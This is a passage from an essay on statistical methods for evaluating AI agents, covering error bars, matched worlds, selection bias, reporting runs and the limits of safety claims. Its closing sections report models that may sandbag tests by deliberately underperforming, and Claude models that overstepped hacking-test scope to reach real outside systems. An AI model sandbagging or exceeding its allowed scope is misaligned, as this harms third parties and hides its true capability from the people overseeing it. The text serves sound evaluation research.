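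GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 1 of 32 games (3%) with basic actions and 27 of 32 (84%) with skills. If the games are independent, the Wilson intervals are about 1% to 16% with basic actions and 68% to 93% with skills.

The right unit for calculating error bars also depends on the claim. Cupiał and colleagues report average progress over 14 models (0.69% ± 0.16 with basic actions and 1.98% ± 0.33 with skills) and calculate the standard errors from the 14 model averages. These error bars show how much the result might change with a different choice of models, so running more games per model would do little to shrink them.

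### Comparing agents in matched worlds

When two agents play different worlds, one of them may get the easier ones. Matched worlds, in which both agents play the same seeds, remove much of this luck. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the agents' averages across worlds and $r$ is the correlation between these averages, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\,r\,s_A s_B}{n_w}}.$$

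Suppose each agent runs in ten worlds and its scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. With separate worlds, the correlation $r$ between the agents' scores is zero, and the standard error of the difference in their mean scores is 13.4 points. With matched worlds and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 6.0 points. Getting 6.0 with separate worlds would take 50 worlds per agent.

If the standard deviations are equal, matching improves precision as much as running $1/(1-r)$ times as many worlds. A correlation of 0.8 is high for single runs, because the noise in each run lowers the correlation. On Unsatz, difficulty shared by all agents made up 53% of the variance in single outcomes, so matching there is equivalent to running about twice as many worlds. Miller reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular question sets. Matching makes a comparison less precise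 only if the correlation is negative, meaning that one agent tends to do well in the worlds where the other does badly.

The simplest calculation uses the difference between the two agents' scores in each world, as Yi and colleagues did with EviCraft's matched worlds. In the table of ten worlds, agent A leads by 18 points on average. If the agents had earned the same scores in separate worlds, the standard error would be 15.6 points and the lead could easily be due to chance. But the ten differences have a standard deviation of only 17.5 points, because both agents did well in worlds 5 to 8 and badly in worlds 1, 2 and 4. The standard error is therefore 5.5 points, and the t interval for the lead runs from about 5 to 31 points.

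The separate intervals for the two agents, 26% to 74% for A and 6% to 58% for B, overlap a great deal, but when the worlds are matched, this doesn't imply that there is no real difference. The evaluator should report an interval for the difference between the two agents.

### The sign-flip test

With only ten differences, an evaluator may prefer the sign-flip test, which doesn't assume a bell curve. If the two agents were interchangeable in every world, their results in any world would be just as likely to have been swapped, which would reverse the sign of the difference.

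The evaluator goes through every combination of signs and counts those whose average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Ten worlds have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. In the example, 32 of them give an average of at least 18 points in either direction, so the p-value is $32/1024$, or 3.1%. For more than about 20 worlds, a program can try 10,000 random combinations instead.

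A flip has to swap all of a world's runs at once, since flipping single runs would again treat repeats as independent. With $n_w$ worlds, the smallest possible p-value is $2/2^{n_w}$. This is 6.25% for five worlds, so a sign-flip test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six worlds, even if one agent beats the other in all of them.

When two agents each play every world once, only the worlds where one agent won and the other lost affect the test. For example, in *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) added a module to a language-model agent that calculates the probability of each hidden state of the world. One of the problems they tested it on is a classic in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent can either open a door or listen for the tiger, which gives the right answer 85% of the time.

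They planned to run every method on the same 300 seeds, three times each. That would have required around 100,000 calls to a paid model, so they ran 40 seeds once, and 25 for tests of single components. They disclose this and call their estimates suggestive.

The agent with the module succeeded on 38 of the 40 tiger seeds and the plain agent on 32. If the agents ran in separate worlds, an exact test gives a p-value of about 9%. If they ran in matched worlds, the p-value depends on which seeds each agent failed. If the plain agent also failed the two seeds that the agent with the module failed, then there are six seeds where only the agent with the module succeeded and none where only the plain agent did, and the p-value is 3.1%. If the plain agent succeeded on those two seeds, the counts are eight and two, and the p-value is 11%. Readers therefore cannot run the matched test when an evaluator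 publishes only the totals.

The interval Chattopadhayay and Halder give for the new agent's average reward runs from −4.4 to 8.2, which includes zero, although they write that it is the only interval to exclude zero.

On the second task, an attack on a simulated computer network, the intervals for all three methods overlapped heavily. The new agent's interval was about ±13 points of reward, and 300 seeds would have narrowed it to about ±5. Matching seeds doesn't remove the agent's own randomness. The same set-up succeeded on 95% of the tiger seeds in the main test and 84% in the smaller one, and the results differed even on seeds that both tests used.

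### Duplicate deals and mirrored games

Duplicate bridge has long used the matched-world design to account for the luck of the deal. Several tables play the same deals, and each pair's score depends on how it did compared with other pairs that held the same cards.

With two players, the organisers can go further and play each deal twice, with the players in swapped seats. Let $\delta$ be player A's advantage in skill and $L$ the advantage that the cards give to the first seat. A's results from the two games are

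$$x_1=\delta+L+e_1,\qquad x_2=\delta-L+e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the remaining noise. Their average is $\delta+(e_1+e_2)/2$, so the luck of the deal has gone. (Software agents must not remember the first game, or they would know the opponent's cards.) The cancellation is exact only if the cards are worth as much to A as to B.

On Game Arena, Plomecka and colleagues can use such mirrored games, in which two models swap places under the same random seed. In Four in a Row, for example, the first player can force a win with perfect play, so a model that went first more often could look stronger than it is. Plomecka and colleagues also check their intervals by resampling mirrored games together.

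Luck that helps A in one game of the pair hurts A in the other, so the two results tend to move in opposite directions. Treating them as independent would make the error bar too wide, which is a different reason for keeping them together than the one for repeats in one world.

### Subtracting the value of chance events

Duplicate deals and matched worlds leave in the luck that arises during play, such as finding a rare item in a chest. Control variates can remove some of it. A control variate is a quantity that has a known average and rises and falls with the score. When it is above or below its average, the evaluator can subtract the difference from the score.

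Let $V(h)$ be any estimate, fixed before the test, of the final result from situation $h$. At the $k$-th chance event, the situation is $h_k$, the possible outcomes $c$ have known probabilities $P(c\mid h_k)$, and $c_k$ is the one that occurred. The luck in that event is the value of the actual outcome minus the average value over all possible outcomes, and the corrected score subtracts the luck in every event:

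$$D_k=V(h_k,c_k)-\sum_c P(c\mid h_k)\,V(h_k,c),\qquad \hat y=y-\sum_k D_k.$$

Suppose a chest holds iron 20% of the time, and the evaluator estimates that the agent wins 60% of runs with the iron and 20% without it. The estimated average win rate is $0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.2=0.28$. Finding iron raises the estimated chance of winning by 0.32, so the evaluator subtracts 0.32 for good luck, and a win counts as 0.68 and a loss as −0.32. Finding none lowers the chance by 0.08, so the evaluator adds 0.08 for bad luck, and a win counts as 1.08 and a loss as 0.08.

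A poor estimate $V$ makes the score noisier but doesn't bias the corrected average. Whatever has happened before the event, $D_k$ averages zero over the possible outcomes, because the formula subtracts the average over those outcomes. The agent can react to what it finds but can't influence the draw. In the chest example, the estimates are correct and the variance falls by only 13%, because most of the luck comes from other sources.

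*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) developed this idea for poker. It corrects for the luck of the cards and for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. If a program bluffs 30% of the time in some situation, whether it bluffs in a particular hand is partly luck. In no-limit poker, AIVAT cut the number of hands needed for a statistical conclusion by more than a factor of ten.

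Poker suits the method because the rules determine the probability of every card. In an open world, the evaluator would need a log of every chance event, the probabilities of its outcomes just before it happened, and an estimate of how much each outcome is worth. NetHack's source code contains the probabilities for many fights and item drops, so a partial correction seems feasible. Minecraft's generator makes an enormous number of linked choices about terrain, and nobody can list the alternatives to a particular cave with their probabilities.

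Correcting for the agent's own choices would also require the probability of each possible action. These probabilities are hard to obtain because a language model can express the same action in many different texts, and companies that offer models through an API usually don't reveal all the probabilities.

A simpler version needs only a scripted agent that is cheap to run. The evaluator runs it in thousands of random worlds to get its average score $\bar x_{\text{gen}}$, then in the test worlds to get $\bar x_{\text{test}}$. If the script does unusually well there, the test worlds are probably easier than average, and the evaluator lowers the real agent's score:

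$$\hat\mu=\bar y-\beta\,(\bar x_{\text{test}}-\bar x_{\text{gen}}).$$

The factor $\beta$ is how many points higher the agent tends to score in worlds where the script scores one point higher. If the evaluator estimates $\beta$ from a pilot and draws the test worlds at random, the correction introduces no bias. Suppose the script wins 10% of runs in general and 15% in the test worlds, the agent wins 34% in the test worlds, and $\beta$ is 0.8. The corrected score is then $34 - 0.8 \times (15 - 10) = 30$%.

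With the best $\beta$ and a precise $\bar x_{\text{gen}}$, the correction reduces the variance by a fraction $r^2$, where $r$ is now the correlation between the script's and the agent's scores across worlds. A correlation of 0.6 removes 36% of the variance. The correction can't help with goals that the script never reaches. In a matched comparison with the same $\beta$ for both agents, it cancels out, so it is mainly useful for estimating one agent's success rate.

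## Reporting every run and guarding against selection

The intervals in the previous section assume that every run counts, whatever its result. If an evaluator leaves out runs because they went badly, the formulas still give an interval, but it describes only the remaining runs.

### How luck becomes a result

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of winning each run. Its chance of at least one win in 20 runs is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. An evaluator who makes 20 runs and publishes a recording of the best one will usually have a win to show. The recording proves that the agent can win, but it doesn't distinguish this agent from one that wins every time.

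Stopping at the first win is misleading too, even if the evaluator reports the number of attempts. If the first win comes on run $N$, the obvious estimate of the success rate is $1/N$. For the 5% agent, this estimate averages about 16%, mainly because a lucky win on the first run counts as 100%. Fixing the number of runs beforehand is better. An evaluator who prefers to stop after $c \ge 2$ wins can use the unbiased estimate $(c-1)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is now the total number of runs. If the third win comes on run 41, the estimate is $2/40$, or 5%.

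Some evaluators restart runs that begin badly and don't count the abandoned attempts. The weak agent from the first section wins 90% of the time in the easy fifth of worlds and 10% elsewhere. If the evaluator abandons half of its runs in hard worlds this way, easy worlds make up a third of the remaining runs, and the score rises from 26% to 37%.

Choosing the seed can help even more, and speedrunners do it openly. TASVideos, a site for speedruns made with software tools, describes a NetHack run whose makers set the computer's clock to a particular date and time to get the best possible start. The run won in 2,071 turns, fewer than the record for unassisted play at the time. In a forum thread called *Interesting DOS NetHack random seeds list*, players used a program to search seeds until it found a hero who starts with a cream pie and gloves that might be magical. Viewers of these runs know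 that the makers chose a favorable seed. If an evaluator tries 100 seeds and publishes only the best result without saying so, readers will attribute that result to the agent's ability.

The choice of a representative run can change a paper's conclusion. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026), which presents a network of claims from scientific papers, repeated one comparison three times and got p-values of 0.070, 0.022 and 0.180. The main text reports the second run, the only one below the usual 5% threshold. The researchers say they chose it because it agreed best with the other two, and they disclose all three values, so readers can see how much the choice mattered.

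Tuning an agent on the test worlds is a slower form of selection, which a sealed panel prevents.

### The winner's curse

Selection can bias results even when every run is reported. The agent at the top of a leaderboard is usually good but probably also lucky, so its score tends to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of the effect from a benchmark's own results. They draw many random subsets of the tasks and find the top-scoring agent on each. They then measure how far that agent's score on the subset exceeds its score on the full benchmark, and scale the average excess down to the full number of tasks.

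SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and 173 entries. Two leaders were tied at 79.2%, and the estimated excess in the top score was 0.9 percentage points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this excess. Across 14 benchmarks, the excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues also ranked agents on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

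The excess, like the standard deviations discussed earlier, would be about three times as large with 50 generated worlds as with 500 tasks. But generated worlds allow a simpler remedy, which is to run the winner again in new worlds and publish that score.

### Fifty games of Zork

*Stuck in the Maze* describes a first test in which language models running on a home computer played Zork, a text adventure from 1981. One agent scored 35 points in a good run, but most runs scored zero. Anyone who saw only the good run would have badly overestimated the agent.

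The sequel, *Same Agent, Different Score*, draws on fifty playthroughs. The best model in its final test, Gemma 4 26B, played five games of up to 100 turns and scored 25, 25, 0, 40 and 5, an average of 19. Someone who played three such games and reported only the best would report 34 on average. Zork's map is the same in every game, so differences between worlds can't explain the spread. The model took different routes and risks, and it died in four of the five games.

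The rules for stopping and discarding runs also made a large difference:

| Rules | Gemma 4 26B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a run only if it repeats an exact loop of actions; replace a missing answer with a made-up action | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| Also stop a run that stays around one place; discard runs with repeated connection errors | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| As above, but let the agent stay if most of its recent actions differ | 19.0 | 12.0 |

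Mistral was ahead under the first two sets of rules and Gemma under the third, though none of these leads is clear with so few games. Logs of every turn showed that the second set had wrongly stopped two of Gemma's five runs in the kitchen, where the agent was collecting useful items.

Changing the rule was reasonable, but the final comparison then needs new runs, as with a broken world. Otherwise, researchers may stop making repairs as soon as the agent they favour is ahead.

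### Selection by the evaluator and search by the system

An agent that saves the game before a fight and reloads after losing keeps the best of several attempts, as an evaluator does when reporting the best of 20 runs. The agent's retries are part of how it plays, so anyone who uses it benefits from them, whereas a user who runs an agent once can't expect to match the evaluator's best run. Search by the agent is a real ability, provided that the test counts all the resources it uses and the real task also allows retries.

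*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 25 text adventures that includes Zork, let every agent return to any earlier step of its game. The models played notably better with this option. *Planarian* (2026) describes a similar tool, tried in a simplified Minecraft with added dangers such as creepers and lava. After a death, the agent went back to an earlier state, tried another plan and reached a higher score. The tool removes from the saved records any facts that a player couldn't have seen. But the agent still has information about how its first plan ended, which a player with one life would get too late to use.

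A fair test of such a tool gives plain retries the same resources. *Returning to Development States* (2026) compares two ways for a coding agent to recover from a failed run. Either a fresh agent continues from a saved state of the computer, or a new attempt starts from the beginning. Both use the same model and the same total budget for running it.

Keeping the best attempt can be worthwhile even when it is weak evidence of which agent is better. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times.

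Keeping the best of three attempts produced a better program, raising the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst combinations. But three attempts were too few to rank the agents, because the weaker of two combinations came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons that used three runs of each.

One study chose the best attempt on one set of flights and scored it on another, so that luck in the selection didn't inflate the score. It also removed attempts that broke the rules before choosing. Only ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, but those ten included the seven highest scores. An evaluator who wants to report the best run should therefore check it for cheating and bugs first.

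### Antithesis and NetHack

Antithesis's NetHack system, which Ryan and colleagues presented in November 2026, relies heavily on search. Their post, which is the company's account of its own product, has a section headed "Luck is a skill", and the system can indeed use search to find lucky outcomes.

Grieser (2026), in *My quest to see all of Tetris*, describes how Antithesis usually plays games. The system runs short trials of random inputs from known situations, measures what each trial achieved, and saves the situations that look promising. It stores every input, so it can recreate any moment exactly and continue from there in a different way. At Antithesis, beating a game normally means finding a set of inputs that leads to a win.

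For ordinary programs, the system also supplies the random numbers, and it can go back and let events turn out differently. According to the documentation of moonpool, a separate tool that uses the same idea, once a run has reached one rare event, continuing from there with new random numbers is far more likely to reach a second one than restarting with a new seed. In NetHack, the search can continue after a lost fight because the system can return to a moment before the fight and try something else. Ryan and colleagues write that the user, who may be an AI agent, describes only part of the task and the search fills in the rest.

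To see how much this helps, suppose a game consists of ten dangerous fights, and a player has a 50% chance of surviving each. With a single life, the chance of winning is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. A player who restarts the game after every death needs 2,046 fights on average to win, whereas an equally skilled player who can save before each fight needs only 20.

Antithesis itself draws this distinction in a post about the 1985 shooting game Gradius. A "linear agent", such as a human, gets one attempt and needs a complex strategy to stay alive. The company's system can save and reload at any point, so a very simple strategy is enough.

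The success rate of nearly 80% mentioned earlier therefore measures how often the system finds a winning course of play. This ability is useful in software testing, where an engineer wants the rare sequence of events that crashes a program and doesn't mind how many attempts fail. But a player who gets one attempt has to decide before knowing how a fight will go, and the wins don't show that the system can do this. To measure that ability, Antithesis would have to freeze the strategy and play new dungeons from start to finish without reloading.

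The reported median time to victory is under two minutes, but it covers only the seeds on which the system won. Combined with the win rate, it guarantees a win within two minutes on only about 40% of all seeds.

An agent can also get around luck by predicting the game's random numbers, as a program did in 2019 to win NetHack on a public server. According to NetHackWiki, the server now takes its seeds from an unpredictable source and changes them during play. An evaluator should likewise hide the seed from an agent that has the game's source code, because with both the agent may be able to calculate the dungeon.

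### A reporting template

Readers can't detect selection if a report leaves out the failed runs. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents. None showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. The paper also rescored existing outputs under different rules. In the largest case, changing the definition of a pass lowered a pass rate from 34.2% to 13.3%.

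The template below is filled in for an invented Minecraft test:

| Line | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Seed rule and list | 40 seeds calculated from a lottery draw held after the developers froze the agent; full list attached | Whether anyone picked or swapped worlds |
| Game version and settings | Minecraft Java Edition 1.21.4, Normal difficulty, default starting point | Whether the seeds still give the same worlds |
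| Attempts | 84 started, 80 finished, 4 discarded after server crashes and repeated | Whether bad runs are missing |
| Successes per world | Two runs in each world: 2 wins in 7 worlds, 1 win in 8, none in 25; list by seed attached | Whether a few worlds supply most of the wins |
| Baselines in the same worlds | Do-nothing agent 0 of 40, random agent 0 of 40, script 3 of 40 | How much of the score requires little or no skill |
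| Success rule | The agent holds a diamond within one hour of game time | Whether the rule fits the claim |
| Routes | 17 mined with the agent's own iron pickaxe, 4 from chests (in 2 worlds), 1 other | Which abilities led to the wins |
| Score, interval and unit | 27.5%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 40% from 40 world averages | Whether the interval treats repeats as independent |
| Fixed in advance | Agent, worlds, number of runs, time limit, success rule, routes and discard rule; a comparison by landscape came later | Which choices the results could have influenced |

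With these lines, a reader can redo much of the analysis. For example, if all four discarded runs count as failures, the agent has 22 wins in 84 attempts, or 26%, so discarding them hardly changes the win rate. A reader can also see that the interval is wider than the 18% to 37% that 80 independent runs would give.

Masters and colleagues recommend also publishing the record of every run, the scoring rule, and a list of what the score leaves out. Others can then ask questions the evaluator didn't think of. Kenny, whose agent won NetHack on its third attempt, made all three runs available.

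### Two quick audits of a published result

A reader can remove the best world and recompute the score. In the Minecraft example, the score falls only from 27.5% to 25.6%. Suppose instead that an agent wins six of 50 runs across ten worlds, with five of those wins in one world. Without that world, its score falls from 12% to 2%.

Removing the best world can never raise the average, so the lower figure isn't a better estimate. But a large drop shows that the result depends on one world and that the evaluator should test more worlds. When comparing two agents, the reader should remove each world in turn. In the previous section's table of ten worlds, agent A's lead of 18 points stays between 16 and 22 points whichever world is removed. In MC-EvoBench, by contrast, removing one agent seed turned the apparent gain from practice into a loss.

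Rankings based on very large datasets can be just as fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) tested platforms that rank language models by comparing their answers in pairs. Removing as little as 0.003% of the comparisons could change which model came first, because the top models' scores were so close.

The other audit is to ask how many attempts came before the one on show. If the evaluator stopped at the first win and all attempts were independent runs of the same agent, the number of attempts gives a rough interval for its success rate:

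| First win on attempt | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 | 0.8% to 84% |
| 10 | 0.3% to 34% |
| 20 | 0.1% to 18% |

If the report doesn't give the number of attempts, a single win shows only that the agent's win rate is above zero. The count should include attempts by other people with the same set-up. If 20 teams each run the 5% agent once and only winners publish, there is again a 64% chance that at least one team reports a win, and that team can honestly say it won on its first attempt.

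### When one run takes a day

Reporting every run takes little effort, but extra runs can be expensive. If an evaluator can do only five day-long runs, it usually makes sense to use five different worlds, publish all five results and make a modest claim. Saving checkpoints and measuring partial progress can provide more information from the same number of days.

Suppose a day-long task has four stages of six hours each, and the agent passes them 90%, 80%, 50% and 25% of the time. Its chance of finishing the whole task is the product, 9%. Eight full runs have a 47% chance of all failing, and on average only about three of them reach the last stage. If the evaluator instead starts eight runs at each stage from saved games, the runs take at most the same eight days in total and give eight results for every stage.

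The product of the measured pass rates is a fair estimate only if the saved games are typical of what the agent reaches by itself. A search like Antithesis's continues from the most promising states, but an evaluator who wants a success rate has to choose at random among all the states in which the agent passed the previous stage, including those where it barely survived. If every saved game comes from one excellent run, the later stages will look too easy. Eight continuations of the same saved game also provide less information than eight separate runs, because they share a world and a history.

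A saved game must also include the agent's notes and memory if the evaluator wants to test the same agent. In *Returning to Development States*, the new agent deliberately starts without the old one's memory, which helps it find a different solution but changes what a stage test measures. *Planarian* warns that taking snapshots may affect a game's timing and change the outcome.

Scoring partial progress makes a failed run more informative. Phan and colleagues marked the essential puzzles and milestones in each of their text adventures, and scored each agent by the largest share it had reached at any point. They didn't rely on the games' own points, which often reward exploration rather than progress towards the end. They stopped each run after 500 steps because longer runs added very little progress.

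Without hints, GPT-5 reached 37.8% of the milestones on average, and with the official hint booklets it reached 70.0%. Counting only finished games could have hidden much of that difference, since most models still failed to finish most of the games even with hints. But progress through the early stages is weak evidence about whether a model can complete the last stage if that stage needs a skill the others don't.

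An evaluator can also save time by using earlier results to choose a smaller set of tasks or worlds, but the selection can reflect luck in those results. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) guards against this by using past runs to choose tasks and checking the choice only on later runs. In one of its datasets, two runs had different outcomes on an average of 21% of the tasks, so a world that separated two agents well in earlier runs may not do so again.

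## What the results can support in a safety claim

Companies and governments use agent tests to judge whether a model could do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks. Even when the evaluator reports every run, people disagree about how much one success among 99 failures should count.

### Should a lucky success count?

One view is that a single success in an easy world should count for very little. Someone who forecasts how much work agents will take over, or decides whether an agent may manage a hospital's records, needs to know how the agent usually performs. An agent that succeeded once because its world was easy will probably fail the next time.

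The other view is that harm may take only one success. An attacker with an AI agent can ignore failures and keep looking for an easy target, just as a burglar who is bad at picking locks can try a hundred doors looking for an unlocked one. On this view, discounting a success because the target was easy would be a mistake, since there are easy targets outside the test too.

People who hold these views can agree on the agent's success rate and still disagree about what it implies. The implications depend on how many attempts are possible, who chooses the world, and whether anyone notices the failures.

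Under the pass@k formula, an agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Ordinary use can produce rare failures through repetition, even without an attacker. If a company runs an agent a million times a day, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per run happens about once a day.

Retries help less when success depends mostly on the world. One of the invented agents in an earlier section succeeds 50% of the time in the 2% of worlds that are easy and 0.1% of the time elsewhere, or about 1.1% overall. If worlds are targets, the danger from this agent depends heavily on who picks them:

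| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One, at a random target | 1.1% |
| 100, all at the same random target | 11% |
| 100, each at a new random target | 67% |
| One, at a target the attacker knows to be easy | 50% |

Failures may also alert someone. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure has a probability $d$ of alerting a defender, who then stops all further attempts. However many attempts the attacker plans, the chance of succeeding before that happens is at most

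$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}.$$

For $p=1\%$, this limit is 50% if defenders notice one failure in a hundred, 9% if they notice one in ten, and 2% if they notice half. (The formula assumes that an alert really ends the attack. An attacker who can come back under another name gets more attempts.)

A 1% success rate is fairly reassuring if the only target is one closely monitored system that the attacker didn't choose, but alarming if the attacker can try thousands of systems without being detected.

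### What fifty failures rule out

An evaluator who wants to claim that an agent can't do something usually has a row of failures to show. The 95% upper bound is the highest success rate at which so many failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. For $n$ independent runs,

$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05,\qquad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero successes in 50 independent runs give an upper bound of 5.8%. If the 50 runs come from ten worlds and the outcome depends only on the world, the effective number of runs is ten and the bound is 26%. (The corresponding limits in the section on error bars were 7% and 31%, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end.)

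Even 5.8% is a weak bound if the agent will get many attempts. If runs are independent, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in $K$ further attempts is $1-0.05^{K/n}$. After 50 failures, this bound is 70% for 20 further attempts and 95% for 50. An evaluator would need about 5,840 failures in a row to bring the bound for 100 further attempts down to 5%.

A convincing claim that an agent can't do a task usually needs more than a count of failed runs, because few evaluators can run enough of them. One option is to make the test easier than reality, with better tools, more time or a head start. An agent that fails even with all of these would probably fail without them. Another option is to separately test a stage that every route to the goal must pass through. If the agent fails 299 independent runs of that stage, each starting from a typical state it could reach, the upper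 bound on its success rate for the whole task is 1% at 95% confidence.

These conclusions assume that the agent tried to succeed. A model may recognise a test and deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If an agent holds back in every test, more runs will make the estimate of its ability more precise, but the estimate will still be too low.

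### Looking for rare worlds on purpose

Testing in random worlds is a slow way to study rare dangers. Suppose 1% of worlds contain a situation in which the agent does something harmful 30% of the time, and it never does so elsewhere. The overall rate of harm is 0.3%. In 400 random worlds, the evaluator can expect about four dangerous ones and has a 30% chance of seeing no harmful act.

An evaluator who can recognise the dangerous worlds can draw many more of them and correct for it afterwards. If the generator makes world $w$ with probability $\pi(w)$ and the evaluator draws it with probability $q(w)$, the estimate from $n$ runs in separately drawn worlds is

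$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(w_i)}{q(w_i)}\,y_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the harmful act occurred and 0 if not. A world that the evaluator draws 50 times too often counts for a fiftieth. When the evaluator draws a set number of worlds from each group $g$, this becomes the weighted average described earlier for hand-picked panels, with $\pi_g$ as the group's share of the generator's output:

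$$\hat\mu=\sum_g \pi_g\,\bar y_g,\qquad \widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat\mu)=\sum_g \pi_g^2\,\frac{s_g^2}{n_g},$$

where $s_g^2$ is the variance of the scores in group $g$ and $n_g$ the number of worlds drawn from it.

Suppose the evaluator runs the agent 200 times on dangerous worlds and sees 60 harmful acts, then runs it 200 times on ordinary worlds and sees none. The estimated rate of harm is $0.01\times0.30+0.99\times0=0.3\%$, and the variance formula gives an interval of only ±0.06 percentage points.

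That interval is far too narrow because the formula sets the rate of harm in ordinary worlds to zero after 200 harmless runs. The upper bound for those worlds is 1.5%, and they make up nearly everything the generator produces, so the overall rate could be as high as about 1.8%. Oversampling gives a good estimate of the known danger but does little to rule out others.

The method fails when the evaluator doesn't know which worlds are dangerous. Suppose a second dangerous kind makes up 0.1% of all worlds, and the agent always does harm in it. This would raise the true rate by a third, but a sample of 200 worlds labelled ordinary would miss it 82% of the time. If the evaluator's rule for drawing worlds can never produce that kind ($q(w)=0$), reweighting can't correct for its absence. An error in the assumed frequency of the known dangerous worlds also biases the estimate. If they make up 3%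 of all worlds and the evaluator assumed 1%, the estimate is three times too low.

The weights also have to match how the world is chosen. The current ones apply when the generator picks it. If an attacker picks it, the relevant number is the 30% from the dangerous group.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

A search through real records can fail in the same way. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but had missed a set in which Claude also had access. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit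 that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident in them.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is decent evidence that such incidents are rare, but finding four known cases is a weak test of a scan. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the searchers already knew the features of these cases.

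Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, but that rate doesn't describe the risk in any particular setting. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Most of the other transcripts probably gave the model no such opportunity.

The rate can be very different where the opportunity exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a challenge that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set for Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Wilson interval is 11% to 35%, but it applies only to that challenge. The result doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in general, though it also can't be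 ignored as a fluke.

### One network, solved in every completed run

The UK AI Security Institute's results from December 1, 2026 raise the question of starting conditions. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards against hacking disabled, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

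Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. For 12 out of 12, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is $0.05^{1/12}$, or 78%, so luck during a run can't plausibly explain the result. If the interrupted run counts as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's lower bound is still 66%.

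However, a set-up error had given the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The chance of a complete attack from outside is a product:

$$P(\text{complete attack})=P(\text{foothold})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{foothold}).$$

On this network, the runs measured something close to the right-hand factor, the chance that the attack succeeds once the agent has a foothold, and it was high. They provide almost no evidence about the chance of getting a foothold, just as testing a Minecraft agent that starts beside diamond ore doesn't show whether it can find ore. If the agent gets a foothold in 5% of attempts, the complete attack succeeds in at most 5% of attempts.

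How much this matters depends on the threat. The accidental start is the right one for an attacker who already has a foothold, perhaps through a dishonest employee. In the next version, the institute plans to test separately a start outside the network and a start with a foothold.

The extra access from the error makes a success weaker evidence of danger but a failure stronger evidence of inability. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, as seems likely, its failures are stronger evidence of inability than they would have been without it. The institute notes, however, that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

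The 23 completed runs by the two Astra models also all used one network, Zero Energy. They measure performance on that network precisely, but they count as only one observation about networks in general. If a model either always or never solves a given network, solving one drawn at random would show only that the model can solve at least 5% of networks, at the same 95% confidence.

The institute built Zero Energy to be hard rather than drawing it at random, so it is reasonable to expect that the models would also get through many networks with weaker defences. That expectation rests on knowledge of how the networks compare, so more runs on Zero Energy wouldn't strengthen it. The network is smaller than most corporate ones and has no cloud systems or real users, which leaves fewer ways in but also less to navigate. It also had no security team watching, so we can't tell from the runs whether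 defenders would have noticed.

Results on other targets are mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% in one group of simulated network attacks, but 52% in tests of evading detection and no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The institute's network was also hardened, and the same model solved it every time. The two evaluators may define "hardened" differently, or their time limits and starting points may have differed. Either way, success on one hardened target is weak evidence of success on another. Two or three runs on each of several different networks would have shown more about how success varies between targets than 12 runs on one network.

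### What METR's evidence can bear

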